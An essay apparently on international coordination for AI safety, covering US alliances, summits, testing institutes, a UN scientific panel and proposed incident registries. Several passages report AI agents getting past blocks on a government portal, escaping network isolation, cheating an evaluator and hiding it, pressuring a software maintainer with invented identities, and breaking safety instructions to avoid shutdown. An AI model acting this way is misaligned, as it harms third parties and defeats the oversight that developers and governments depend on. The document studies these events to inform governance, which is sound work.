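# International coordination on AI safety and the role of US alliances

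## Why AI safety is an international problem

International coordination on AI safety is the effort of governments to agree on how companies and states should build, test and use advanced artificial intelligence, and on what happens when a system does harm. A system may cause harm by accident, when it does something its makers did not intend, or through misuse, when a person uses it to break into computers or build a weapon. Governments have long made similar agreements about aircraft, medicines and nuclear material. But companies in just two countries build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, and those systems can reach almost any computer on the internet. Most governments therefore face risks from foreign companies they cannot inspect.

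### Who builds frontier AI, and with what

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write software, summarise a court judgment and search the web, whereas older programs did a single job. Developers increasingly run these systems as *agents*, which pursue a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human direction.

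AI models can find security flaws in software. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, credited the model Claude Mythos with finding 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in a single release, roughly ten times the yield of earlier AI-assisted efforts. But the Centre also reported that the model it described often got stuck on networks that defenders had divided into separate segments, and needed an expert's help. Attackers can use the same capability to find flaws, and they may be in a different country from the defenders. The *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), from the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warns that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, so an organisation's view of its own risk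 can go out of date within months.

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. How far the Chinese firms trail is disputed. Moonshot claims that its Kimi K3 model beats American competitors on some agent tasks, while the White House has accused the company of improperly using Anthropic's models, as one contributor to Scimex's *Expert Reaction* noted. No other country is close, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the premise that none can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone, though they can keep some freedom of choice by acting together.

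The hardware comes from a different set of countries. Training a frontier model takes computing power, or *compute*, from very large numbers of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, chiefly in Taiwan. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and Japanese firms supply many of the chemicals and production tools. China designs and makes its own AI chips, but export controls (legal limits on selling a technology abroad) prevent it from buying ASML's best machines.

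The models come from two rival countries, but what is needed to build them comes from the United States and a few places that depend on it for their security. Washington can do a lot to slow a competitor, but much of that depends on those partners' cooperation.

### The Australian portal incident

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to an American company got into an Australian government server. The harm was small, but documents from the case show, nearly hour by hour, what a government can and cannot do when an overseas company's system is at fault.

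OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had asked an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public products to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around 4 to 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on 19 June (18 June in the United States), it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

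The portal blocked the agent repeatedly. Anthony Albanese said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that the agent then tried other routes until one worked. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that a flaw let the agent make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server and read it back.

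Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. It reported that Defence Minister Richard Marles said the portal held only aggregated figures on health care use. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

The Australian government did not notice the breach. OpenAI had a record of it by 12 August, after reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It did the review because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, in July. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Apparently nobody knew of the breach for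 about 54 days, and then only OpenAI knew for at least another 29. The government was at fault for the nine-day delay that followed, but even if it had handled the email perfectly, it would have learned of the intrusion 83 days late, and only because OpenAI chose to report it.

Albanese made the breach public on 24 September and called it unacceptable. His options turned out to be thin.

Prosecution was the obvious response, and Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI Institute, called for it. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie pointed to the Commonwealth offence of unauthorised access to restricted data. But an AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company had the required intent or knowledge, even though it did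 not direct the act and perhaps did not foresee it. By November the Australian Federal Police had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

Parliament could question OpenAI, but the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry. He sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised at a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon also said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. This was a real concession, but OpenAI was not obliged to make it.

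New law is the slower route, since the legislation is not due in parliament until 2027. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. It plans a dedicated AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or for failing to report cyber incidents rapidly. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would avoid the problem of intent by punishing a developer that did not take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. Penalties could be hard to collect from a company whose staff and computers are mostly in the United States, though easier if it has assets or business in Australia.

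Australia may have some leverage over AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both have partnerships with proposed data centres that would be among the country's largest and still need government clearance, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). But the government wants the investment, partly because it thinks hosting the training of models would give it more influence over the companies. It also has to consider how the Trump administration would react, since the administration already resents Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s and has described Australian plans to make companies answer for their users' safety as censorship.

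OpenAI's models had other targets besides Australia, and the company notified dozens of third parties about their behaviour. Its agents also took over a communally edited German wiki, and company officials knew of this for weeks without disclosing it, according to a Reuters investigation that CTech summarised. Agents also entered sites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commerce Department, as FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports. The United States therefore has the same problem, but its courts and Congress have authority over the company.

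The argument for international action is that a foreign company tested a system, the system crossed a border, and the affected government had no part in the testing, no right to prompt notice and no ready remedy. Marles called the incident relatively minor, and none of this is evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, but the same gaps would exist if the next server held something more important.

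### Why states do not simply agree to be careful

Even if accidents can hurt everyone, governments may not agree on caution quickly because they face a *collective action problem*, in which each party gains by doing something that leaves all of them worse off when everyone does it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a version of this among companies. A firm that deploys AI agents without checking their work keeps the profit, while the risk spreads across the economy. A government can address this within its own country through liability law, but no authority over governments can do the same between countries.

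A simple model of two states, A and B, each with frontier developers, makes the difficulty precise. Each state can be *cautious*, requiring its developers to test systems thoroughly and slow down when the results are bad, or it can *race*. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are illustrative, with higher numbers better and A's payoff first in each cell.

**Racing alone pays 4 (a prisoner's dilemma)**

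| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is cautious, A gets 3 from caution and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from caution and 1 from racing. Racing is better for A by one point either way, so A races whatever it believes about B. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being cautious. Goodwill does not help, because A would do better by racing even if it were certain that B would be cautious.

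Now change one number.

**Racing alone pays 2 (an assurance game, also called a stag hunt)**

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is cautious, A now prefers caution, with a payoff of 3 rather than 2. If B races, A still prefers to race, with a payoff of 1 rather than 0. A's best choice therefore depends on the probability, *p*, that it assigns to B being cautious. A's expected payoff is 3*p* from caution and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing, so caution is better when *p* is above one half. Two states that both want caution can still end up racing if each thinks the other is more likely to race than to be cautious.

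The two games need different institutions. In the prisoner's dilemma, an institution has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 for racing makes caution the better choice for each state, whatever the other does. The penalty has to be likely as well as large, because a penalty of 2 that is imposed only half the time averages 1, which leaves A indifferent between racing and caution. Rewards for caution, such as access to chips or markets that a racing state would lose, can have the same effect. In the assurance game, an institution has to raise each state's confidence that the other will be cautious above one half. Inspections or shared test results can do this without punishing anyone.

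Whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma or face a problem of trust depends on what a state gains by racing alone. That gain depends on the size of the prize and on how much of the danger falls on the racer. The prize is large if a lead of a few months in AI brings lasting military or economic dominance, and small if rivals catch up quickly. Suppose that winning is worth 5 before counting accidents. If the expected harm to the winner from accidents is 1, racing alone is worth 4 and the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If a badly tested system is likely to escape its maker's control, and the expected harm is 3, racing alone is worth 2 and the problem is one of trust. People who disagree about treaties often disagree about these two quantities, and nobody has measured either well. Governments act on the payoffs they believe in, so a state convinced that it is in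 a prisoner's dilemma will race even if it is wrong.

Some people reject both tables because they think caution itself is the serious mistake. In their view it delays growth and medical advances, so they would not agree that mutual caution is better than mutual racing. President Trump attacked calls to put the brakes on AI at the United Nations in September 2026, which is consistent with that view but also with a belief that America would win the race.

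The tables leave out Australia as well. It has no frontier developer to slow down, so it makes no move in the game, but it suffers part of the harm when others race. Harm to bystanders does not discourage the country that is racing. A country in Australia's position has to find a way to influence A's and B's choices.

### The terms, and the answers on offer

An *alliance* is a lasting security commitment between states. Examples are NATO, the treaty between the United States and Japan, and the treaty the United States has had with Australia since 1951. A *coalition* is a group of states that act together on one matter, whether or not they are allies. A state can join a coalition whose position its ally opposes. On 21 September 2026, Australia joined more than 20 countries in backing a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier AI models, according to The Straits Times'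 *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, while the United States, its main ally, was arguing against such control. *Leverage* is the ability to change another state's choice by giving it something, withholding something from it or threatening it. A *middle power* is a state with real diplomatic or economic weight that is neither the United States nor China, such as Australia, Japan or France.

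There are five main positions on whether and how states should coordinate on AI safety. Supporters of a US-led coalition want Washington to set safety rules with its allies and use their combined control over chips and markets to bring other states in. Those who favour a US-China bargain would start with the two countries that have frontier developers, because restraint by anyone else changes little if those two race. A UN institution would give every state a voice, including those that only bear the risk. The UN took a step in that direction in September 2025 with its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Secretary-General António Guterres presented as a way to align national rules, according to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*. In a coalition without Washington, middle powers would pool their markets and diplomatic influence to set standards that American and Chinese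 companies must meet to do business with them. The fifth position is that there should be no international control, which leaves AI to national law and the companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, came close to this position at the same UN meeting when he rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

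## The international bodies and agreements that exist

Since 2023, governments have created a series of summits, two scientific panels, a network of testing institutes, a reporting scheme for companies and a treaty. Most of these gather evidence or compare ways of testing AI. None could have made OpenAI tell the Australian government about the June 2026 intrusion sooner than it chose to.

### The summits and the International AI Safety Report

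Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. They agreed to study the risks together and to keep meeting, but took on no obligations.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, promised to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model. Each company sets its own level and judges for itself whether a model has reached it. The agreement sets no penalty for breaking the promise.

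After Seoul, the summits' agenda widened beyond safety. Much of the Paris summit in February 2025 was about jobs, energy and access to AI, and about 60 countries signed its closing statement, though the United States and Britain refused. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and made economic development the central topic. The official name also changed, from "Safety Summit" to "Action Summit" to "Impact Summit". Switzerland plans to hold the next one in Geneva in June 2027. The series has no permanent secretariat, so each host can reset the agenda, and nobody is responsible for checking whether earlier promises were kept.

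The most durable product of the Bletchley summit is the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of published research led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 30 governments nominated experts to advise on it. An interim edition came out in May 2024, and according to the UK government the first full edition followed in January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit. A second appeared in February 2026. The report describes what researchers know and where they disagree, and leaves policy to governments, which can use or ignore its findings. The 2025 edition found that developers understand little about how their general-purpose models work, which makes bad behaviour hard to predict or fix.

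### The G7 code and the Council of Europe convention

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Under the code, companies should look for risks before and after release, secure their models against theft and report on what their systems can do. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the code calls for "robust" and "trustworthy" systems without defining either word technically, so two companies could both claim to comply while doing very different things.

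In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a scheme for reporting on the code. A company fills in a questionnaire about how it finds risks, tests models and handles incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Companies report voluntarily, and the OECD does not audit their answers. They describe their procedures rather than particular accidents, so a company could fully explain how it handles incidents without disclosing one.

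The OECD separately runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which relies on news reports. Its entry for July 2026, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), has a machine-written summary and a notice that it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members. The summary describes an autonomous agent's attack on Hugging Face but does not name OpenAI, whose agents carried it out. The monitor can contain only what a company or a journalist has already made public, so it could not have warned Australia about the Medicare portal.

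The one treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. States outside Europe may also join the convention. Early signatories included the United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union, and Canada and Japan signed later. Signing mainly declares an intention. A state is bound once it has ratified the convention, usually with its parliament's approval, and the convention is in force. Entry into force requires five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. No signatory ratified the convention in its first year.

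Even in force, the convention would not address much of the frontier AI problem. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. They may apply its rules directly to private companies or deal with companies through other measures. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The model that entered the Medicare portal was internal, and the portal held aggregated statistics, so the developer could argue that the exemption applied. A conference of the parties would discuss how states were carrying out the treaty, but it would have no inspectors or court.

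### The network of AI security institutes

An *AI security institute* is a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The United States and Britain announced the first two at Bletchley as "safety institutes", and other governments followed. At the Seoul summit, US Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo launched a network of these institutes. CSIS reported that the network's founding statement referred to a "common international understanding" of AI safety but set no specific goals or mechanisms. The institutes' technical staff first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024.

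The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the United States' nine fellow members are its treaty allies. Singapore and Kenya are security partners without a mutual defence treaty, and most EU countries belong to NATO. China and India are not members, although China has bodies that do similar work, such as the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The network includes one of the two countries that build frontier AI and several that supply the hardware.

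The network was partly a way for Washington to lead. CSIS argued in 2024 that it would shape safety practices that mostly affect American companies, and that the United States should take part, especially since the European Union was writing rules for the same companies. The United States later changed its emphasis but stayed in the network. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In February 2026 the American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), described its part in the talks and said it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" and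 for evaluation methods based on the best measurement science.

The members have run three joint testing exercises. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, keeping to the facts in a supplied text, and handling several languages. They found that small differences in how each team ran a test could noticeably change the score. The next exercise covered ten languages. Safeguards tended to work slightly less well in languages other than English, and people still needed to check the grades that AI models gave the answers.

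The third exercise, in 2025, dealt with AI agents. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, and it covered areas including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Its purpose was to develop shared methods for testing agents, not to rank products or approve any for release.

The result of a model evaluation can depend heavily on the test method. Suppose one institute gives a model one attempt at each of a set of hacking tasks, and the model solves 30%. Another institute gives the same model better tools and ten attempts at each task, and it solves 70%. Both results are correct. If two governments had agreed to consult each other whenever a model solved more than half of the tasks, they would disagree about whether they had to consult. Evaluators call bringing out a model's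 full ability *capability elicitation*, and any international rule based on what a model can do needs a common standard for it.

The network (NAAIMES) completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. It recommends that they define what they want to measure before choosing a test, then check whether the test still separates strong models from one another and whether a model might have seen the questions in training. Evaluators should score every model the same way but may vary the prompts, because a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what that model can do. When software grades the answers, evaluators should compare a sample of its grades with human judgments.

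This guidance is useful but rather narrow. It covers existing tests that software can score, such as multiple-choice questions. It leaves out tests of agents, deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model makes a person more dangerous, and *propensity evaluations*, which measure how a model is inclined to behave. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. An evaluator could follow all of it without learning whether an agent that is denied access to a server will look for another way in. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the members intend to expand the guidance, with agents next.

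Individual members have published on problems the network has not settled. Canada's institute considered how much evaluators should disclose. It favoured openness about methods but would withhold test questions on chemical or biological weapons and ways to defeat safeguards, because publishing them could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass the tests. Any system in which states check one another's results will face the same difficulty, because the most important results are risky to share.

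A larger obstacle is that the institutes depend on the companies they examine. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) notes that the British institute can discover a dangerous capability but cannot necessarily make the company strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or submit the model for more tests. Companies choose whether to give access and may withdraw it from an institute that criticises them too harshly. A company can also advertise that a government tested its model without disclosing what the government found. Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own institute but had not yet settled which authority would act on its findings.

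Testing carries its own risk. Wählisch recounts that in July 2026, agents under evaluation by the British institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring what it did. Its staff identified the behaviour, and the institute disclosed it. The institute is one of the best-equipped public testers, so a government that sets up its own should not assume that testing is harmless.

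### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

According to UN figures cited in a Fudan University commentary, 118 countries, most of the UN's membership, had no part in any of the influential international processes on AI governance. To address this, an advisory body set up by Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among governments in September 2024. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 through a resolution that is not legally binding.

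The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Members serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa are the co-chairs. The panel must produce an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it, and shorter briefs on urgent matters. UN officials provide the secretariat but cannot review or approve the findings. The mandate excludes military AI, so the panel does not cover one of the main reasons that states race to develop AI.

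The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and Washington's European allies voted in favour. The United States' alliances did not win it votes on this question. However, the panel cannot require anything of anyone, so allies risked little by voting against Washington, and the result is weak evidence of what they would do if opposing the United States had consequences.

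In a preliminary report published in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes test results less reliable. The panel cited recent estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. The panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may get it too late. The report reflects broad consensus, and no member had to endorse every point, which is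 probably how 40 people from such different countries were able to finish it within months.

The report was meant to give governments a common starting point for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The September 2025 meeting in New York had launched the Dialogue, and the UN scheduled its first full session for Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A second is due in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Every UN member can take part in the Dialogue, which lets governments exchange views but has no power to make rules. In *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA*, BISI, a London research institute, expected tension between supporters and sceptics of central governance to grow once the new bodies began to receive money.

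### The panel's account of the Hugging Face intrusion

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. The brief is about the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and covers events between May and July. Agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round restrictions on their network access, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, using an internal software tool not designed for communication between agents.

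The panel focused mainly on *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what its users intend. More competent systems tend to make fewer ordinary mistakes, but a misaligned system can become more dangerous as it improves because it gets better at reaching the wrong goal. The panel gave the agents at OpenAI as an example, saying that they escaped from the test environment in order to cheat on the evaluation, a goal nobody had assigned them. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's finding that network isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring, and response all failed at once.

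The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) offered two interpretations of the incident. The default interpretation is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The graver concern is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. In that case, better containment would help only until agents learned to plan around it. The panel gave no probability for a severe loss of control and made no recommendations. Instead, it described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could adapt, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

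Critics thought the panel put the emphasis in the wrong place. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the system did what its makers built it to do, because developers gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced the rules weakly, which led logically to harmful shortcuts. They object to treating the agents' messages as evidence of motives, because a language model writes whatever is plausible given its training and the text it receives. They would hold the company liable, which does not depend on a contested theory of catastrophe. On the day of the brief, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also said that the company's management was responsible, not a swarm of agents, according to *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* in the Singaporean newspaper Zaobao.

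The critics are right that the messages cannot show what, if anything, the agents wanted. But the panel's concern can hold without any claim about motive, because agents that hide their cheating make a developer's records less trustworthy, and outsiders have little else to go on. Liability is also easier to use in this case than in others. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies under American law, while Australian prosecutors faced a foreign company and had to prove intent. The agents could have been misaligned and the company careless, so a government could reasonably want both stronger liability and better research on training.

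The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the independent American testing organisation METR, and wider research. It had no authority to enter OpenAI's offices, question staff or demand logs. The panel noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. That is a good argument for pooling incident reports across borders, but neither the panel nor any other international body can require companies to file them.

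### What the existing bodies cannot do

The bodies differ in who belongs and what they supply, but hardly at all in the duties they create.

| Body | Who belongs | What it supplies | Duties it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit series | Varies with the host | Declarations, company promises | None that is legally binding |
| International AI Safety Report | Experts, some nominated by about 30 governments | Review of research | None |
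| G7 code and OECD reporting | Companies that volunteer | Published answers on safety practices | None that is legally binding |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify | Common legal principles | Binding on parties once in force, with wide exemptions |
| Institute network | Nine countries and the EU | Joint tests, guidance for evaluators | None |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Annual reports and briefs | None |
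| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discussion among governments | None |

There is now a fair amount of shared evidence, and work on common test methods has begun. There are no binding international safety standards for frontier models, no international inspections of developers, and no penalties for states that let their companies ignore the rules. The European Union's AI Act binds companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, but it is the law of one bloc, not an agreement among the states that build the models. The UN Security Council, which met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026, can order sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto anything it proposes.

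National governments have not filled the gap either. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study from the China-based World Internet Conference with a co-leader from the University of Cambridge, compared public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and a country without such arrangements has little to contribute to an international system.

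Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argued in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that a loose set of networks adapts faster than a central institution and, like the internet, still works if one part fails. This is persuasive for research and test methods, where several teams can try different approaches and copy what works. It is less persuasive for inspection. Having several bodies helps when one can do a task that another fails at, but none of them is currently responsible for inspection.

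Kerry and colleagues also expected like-minded allies to cooperate most deeply and wider groups to find less common ground. The record so far partly supports this. The institute network, made up largely of the United States and its allies, has run joint tests and agreed on technical guidance, while the UN panel, which includes members from China and Russia, writes reports. But the allies have not given one another any right to inspect a developer or to be told promptly about an accident. Nearly all the companies they would want to inspect in each other's countries are American, so such a right would need US consent.

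## What an international AI institution could do

An institution with more power than the existing bodies could do anything from keeping a register of accidents to deciding who may build the most capable systems. The more it does, the more governments have to give up. A limited role would require them to share information, a larger one would reduce their freedom to write their own rules, and the most powerful would take away their right to develop frontier AI independently. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, maps out much of this range. It bases most of its institutional models on organisations that already deal with aircraft, nuclear material, climate science or disease, and AI differs from all of these in important ways.

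### Scientific assessment and common standards

Scientific assessment requires the least from states. Governments nominate experts and pay for a small staff, and the experts review published research. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 states wrote a recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. Government representatives go through the IPCC's key summaries line by line, which gives governments a stake in the findings, but any changes they make must be consistent with the underlying scientific report.

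The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report already do this work for AI. Their weakness is that there is little research on the risks of advanced AI, and many of those risks involve systems that do not exist yet. AI experts therefore have much less settled research than climate scientists to help them resist political pressure.

An international institution could set common standards to help states align their AI rules with one another. These might specify which tests a developer must run before release, or how it must protect a model's *weights*, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. This approach follows the example of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets minimum safety rules for 193 member countries and leaves national regulators to apply them. Common standards give countries with few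 experts a ready-made set of rules, and companies that sell in many countries don't have to meet incompatible requirements in each one.

But AI changes faster than aircraft do. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Suppose a standard covers every model that costs more than $100 million to train. A developer could match the weakest of those models for $10 million two years later, and for $1 million after four, without having to follow the standard. If the institution lowers the threshold to keep up, it will eventually regulate small businesses. It has to decide whether to control the newest systems or every system above a fixed level of danger, because these soon become different groups.

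### An incident registry

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, and to keep a registry of significant security incidents. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They want the registry to become public eventually, and they want developers to keep frontier models *air-gapped* (cut off from outside networks) at first. They consider voluntary promises by companies inadequate.

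A registry would require companies to report their own failures. Its staff would compare the reports for patterns and warn others. In the Australian portal incident, a duty to report within 72 hours would have cut OpenAI's delay in telling Australia from 29 days to three. It would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the intrusion, because a company can't report what its own monitoring has missed. That is a good reason to combine a registry with containment standards, as the letter does.

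An air gap would have stopped the agent from reaching the portal, but also from doing its research on the live web. Developers can give an isolated model a stored copy of many web pages, but eventually they have to let it use the real internet. A containment standard would need to specify what they must show first.

Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 award, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. This is partly consistent with the letter, which attributes some of them to "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". A registry would be useful in either case, because much of what aviation investigators learn comes from ordinary mistakes. Four days before the letter, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems.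 The Act may be sufficient for Europe, but it does not entitle Australia to information from OpenAI.

The registry would probably fail because companies have reasons to withhold information. A company that reports honestly looks worse than one that keeps quiet, and attackers can learn from a detailed report. Some aviation regulators encourage honesty by shielding people from punishment when they report their own errors. An AI registry could do the same, but it would then be harder to use the reports to hold companies liable.

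Reports also need a common vocabulary. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a standard way of classifying incidents, so officials in different countries can quickly grasp how serious one is. AI incidents are harder to classify. For example, it isn't obvious how serious it would be if a model copied itself out of its developer's control but then failed to improve itself any further.

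### Certifying national regulators

Assessments, standards and registries rely on governments wanting them to work, while certification penalizes governments that don't cooperate. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would audit countries, not companies. Its auditors would check whether a country had adopted the agreed safety rules and could enforce them. Member states would ban imports of products that incorporate AI from countries without a certificate, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. This is a form of *conditional market access*, which lets a company sell a product only if the company or its home state meets agreed rules.

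An international AI institution could be modeled on bodies that judge whether countries meet international standards but have little power of their own, and so rely on governments to penalize violations by restricting access to something valuable, such as their ports. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each government oversees its aviation industry and publishes the results, but it cannot stop a plane from flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, and China and the European Union have related rules. Similarly, ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fail to meet the International Maritime Organization's standards.

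Suppose a fictional country, Tarvia, has two large data centres and one company that trains large models. Under the proposal's example rules, Tarvia would have to license training runs above a certain amount of compute, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Developers would describe their data, training methods and hardware to the regulator in advance. Data centres would account for their chips and refuse unlicensed customers.

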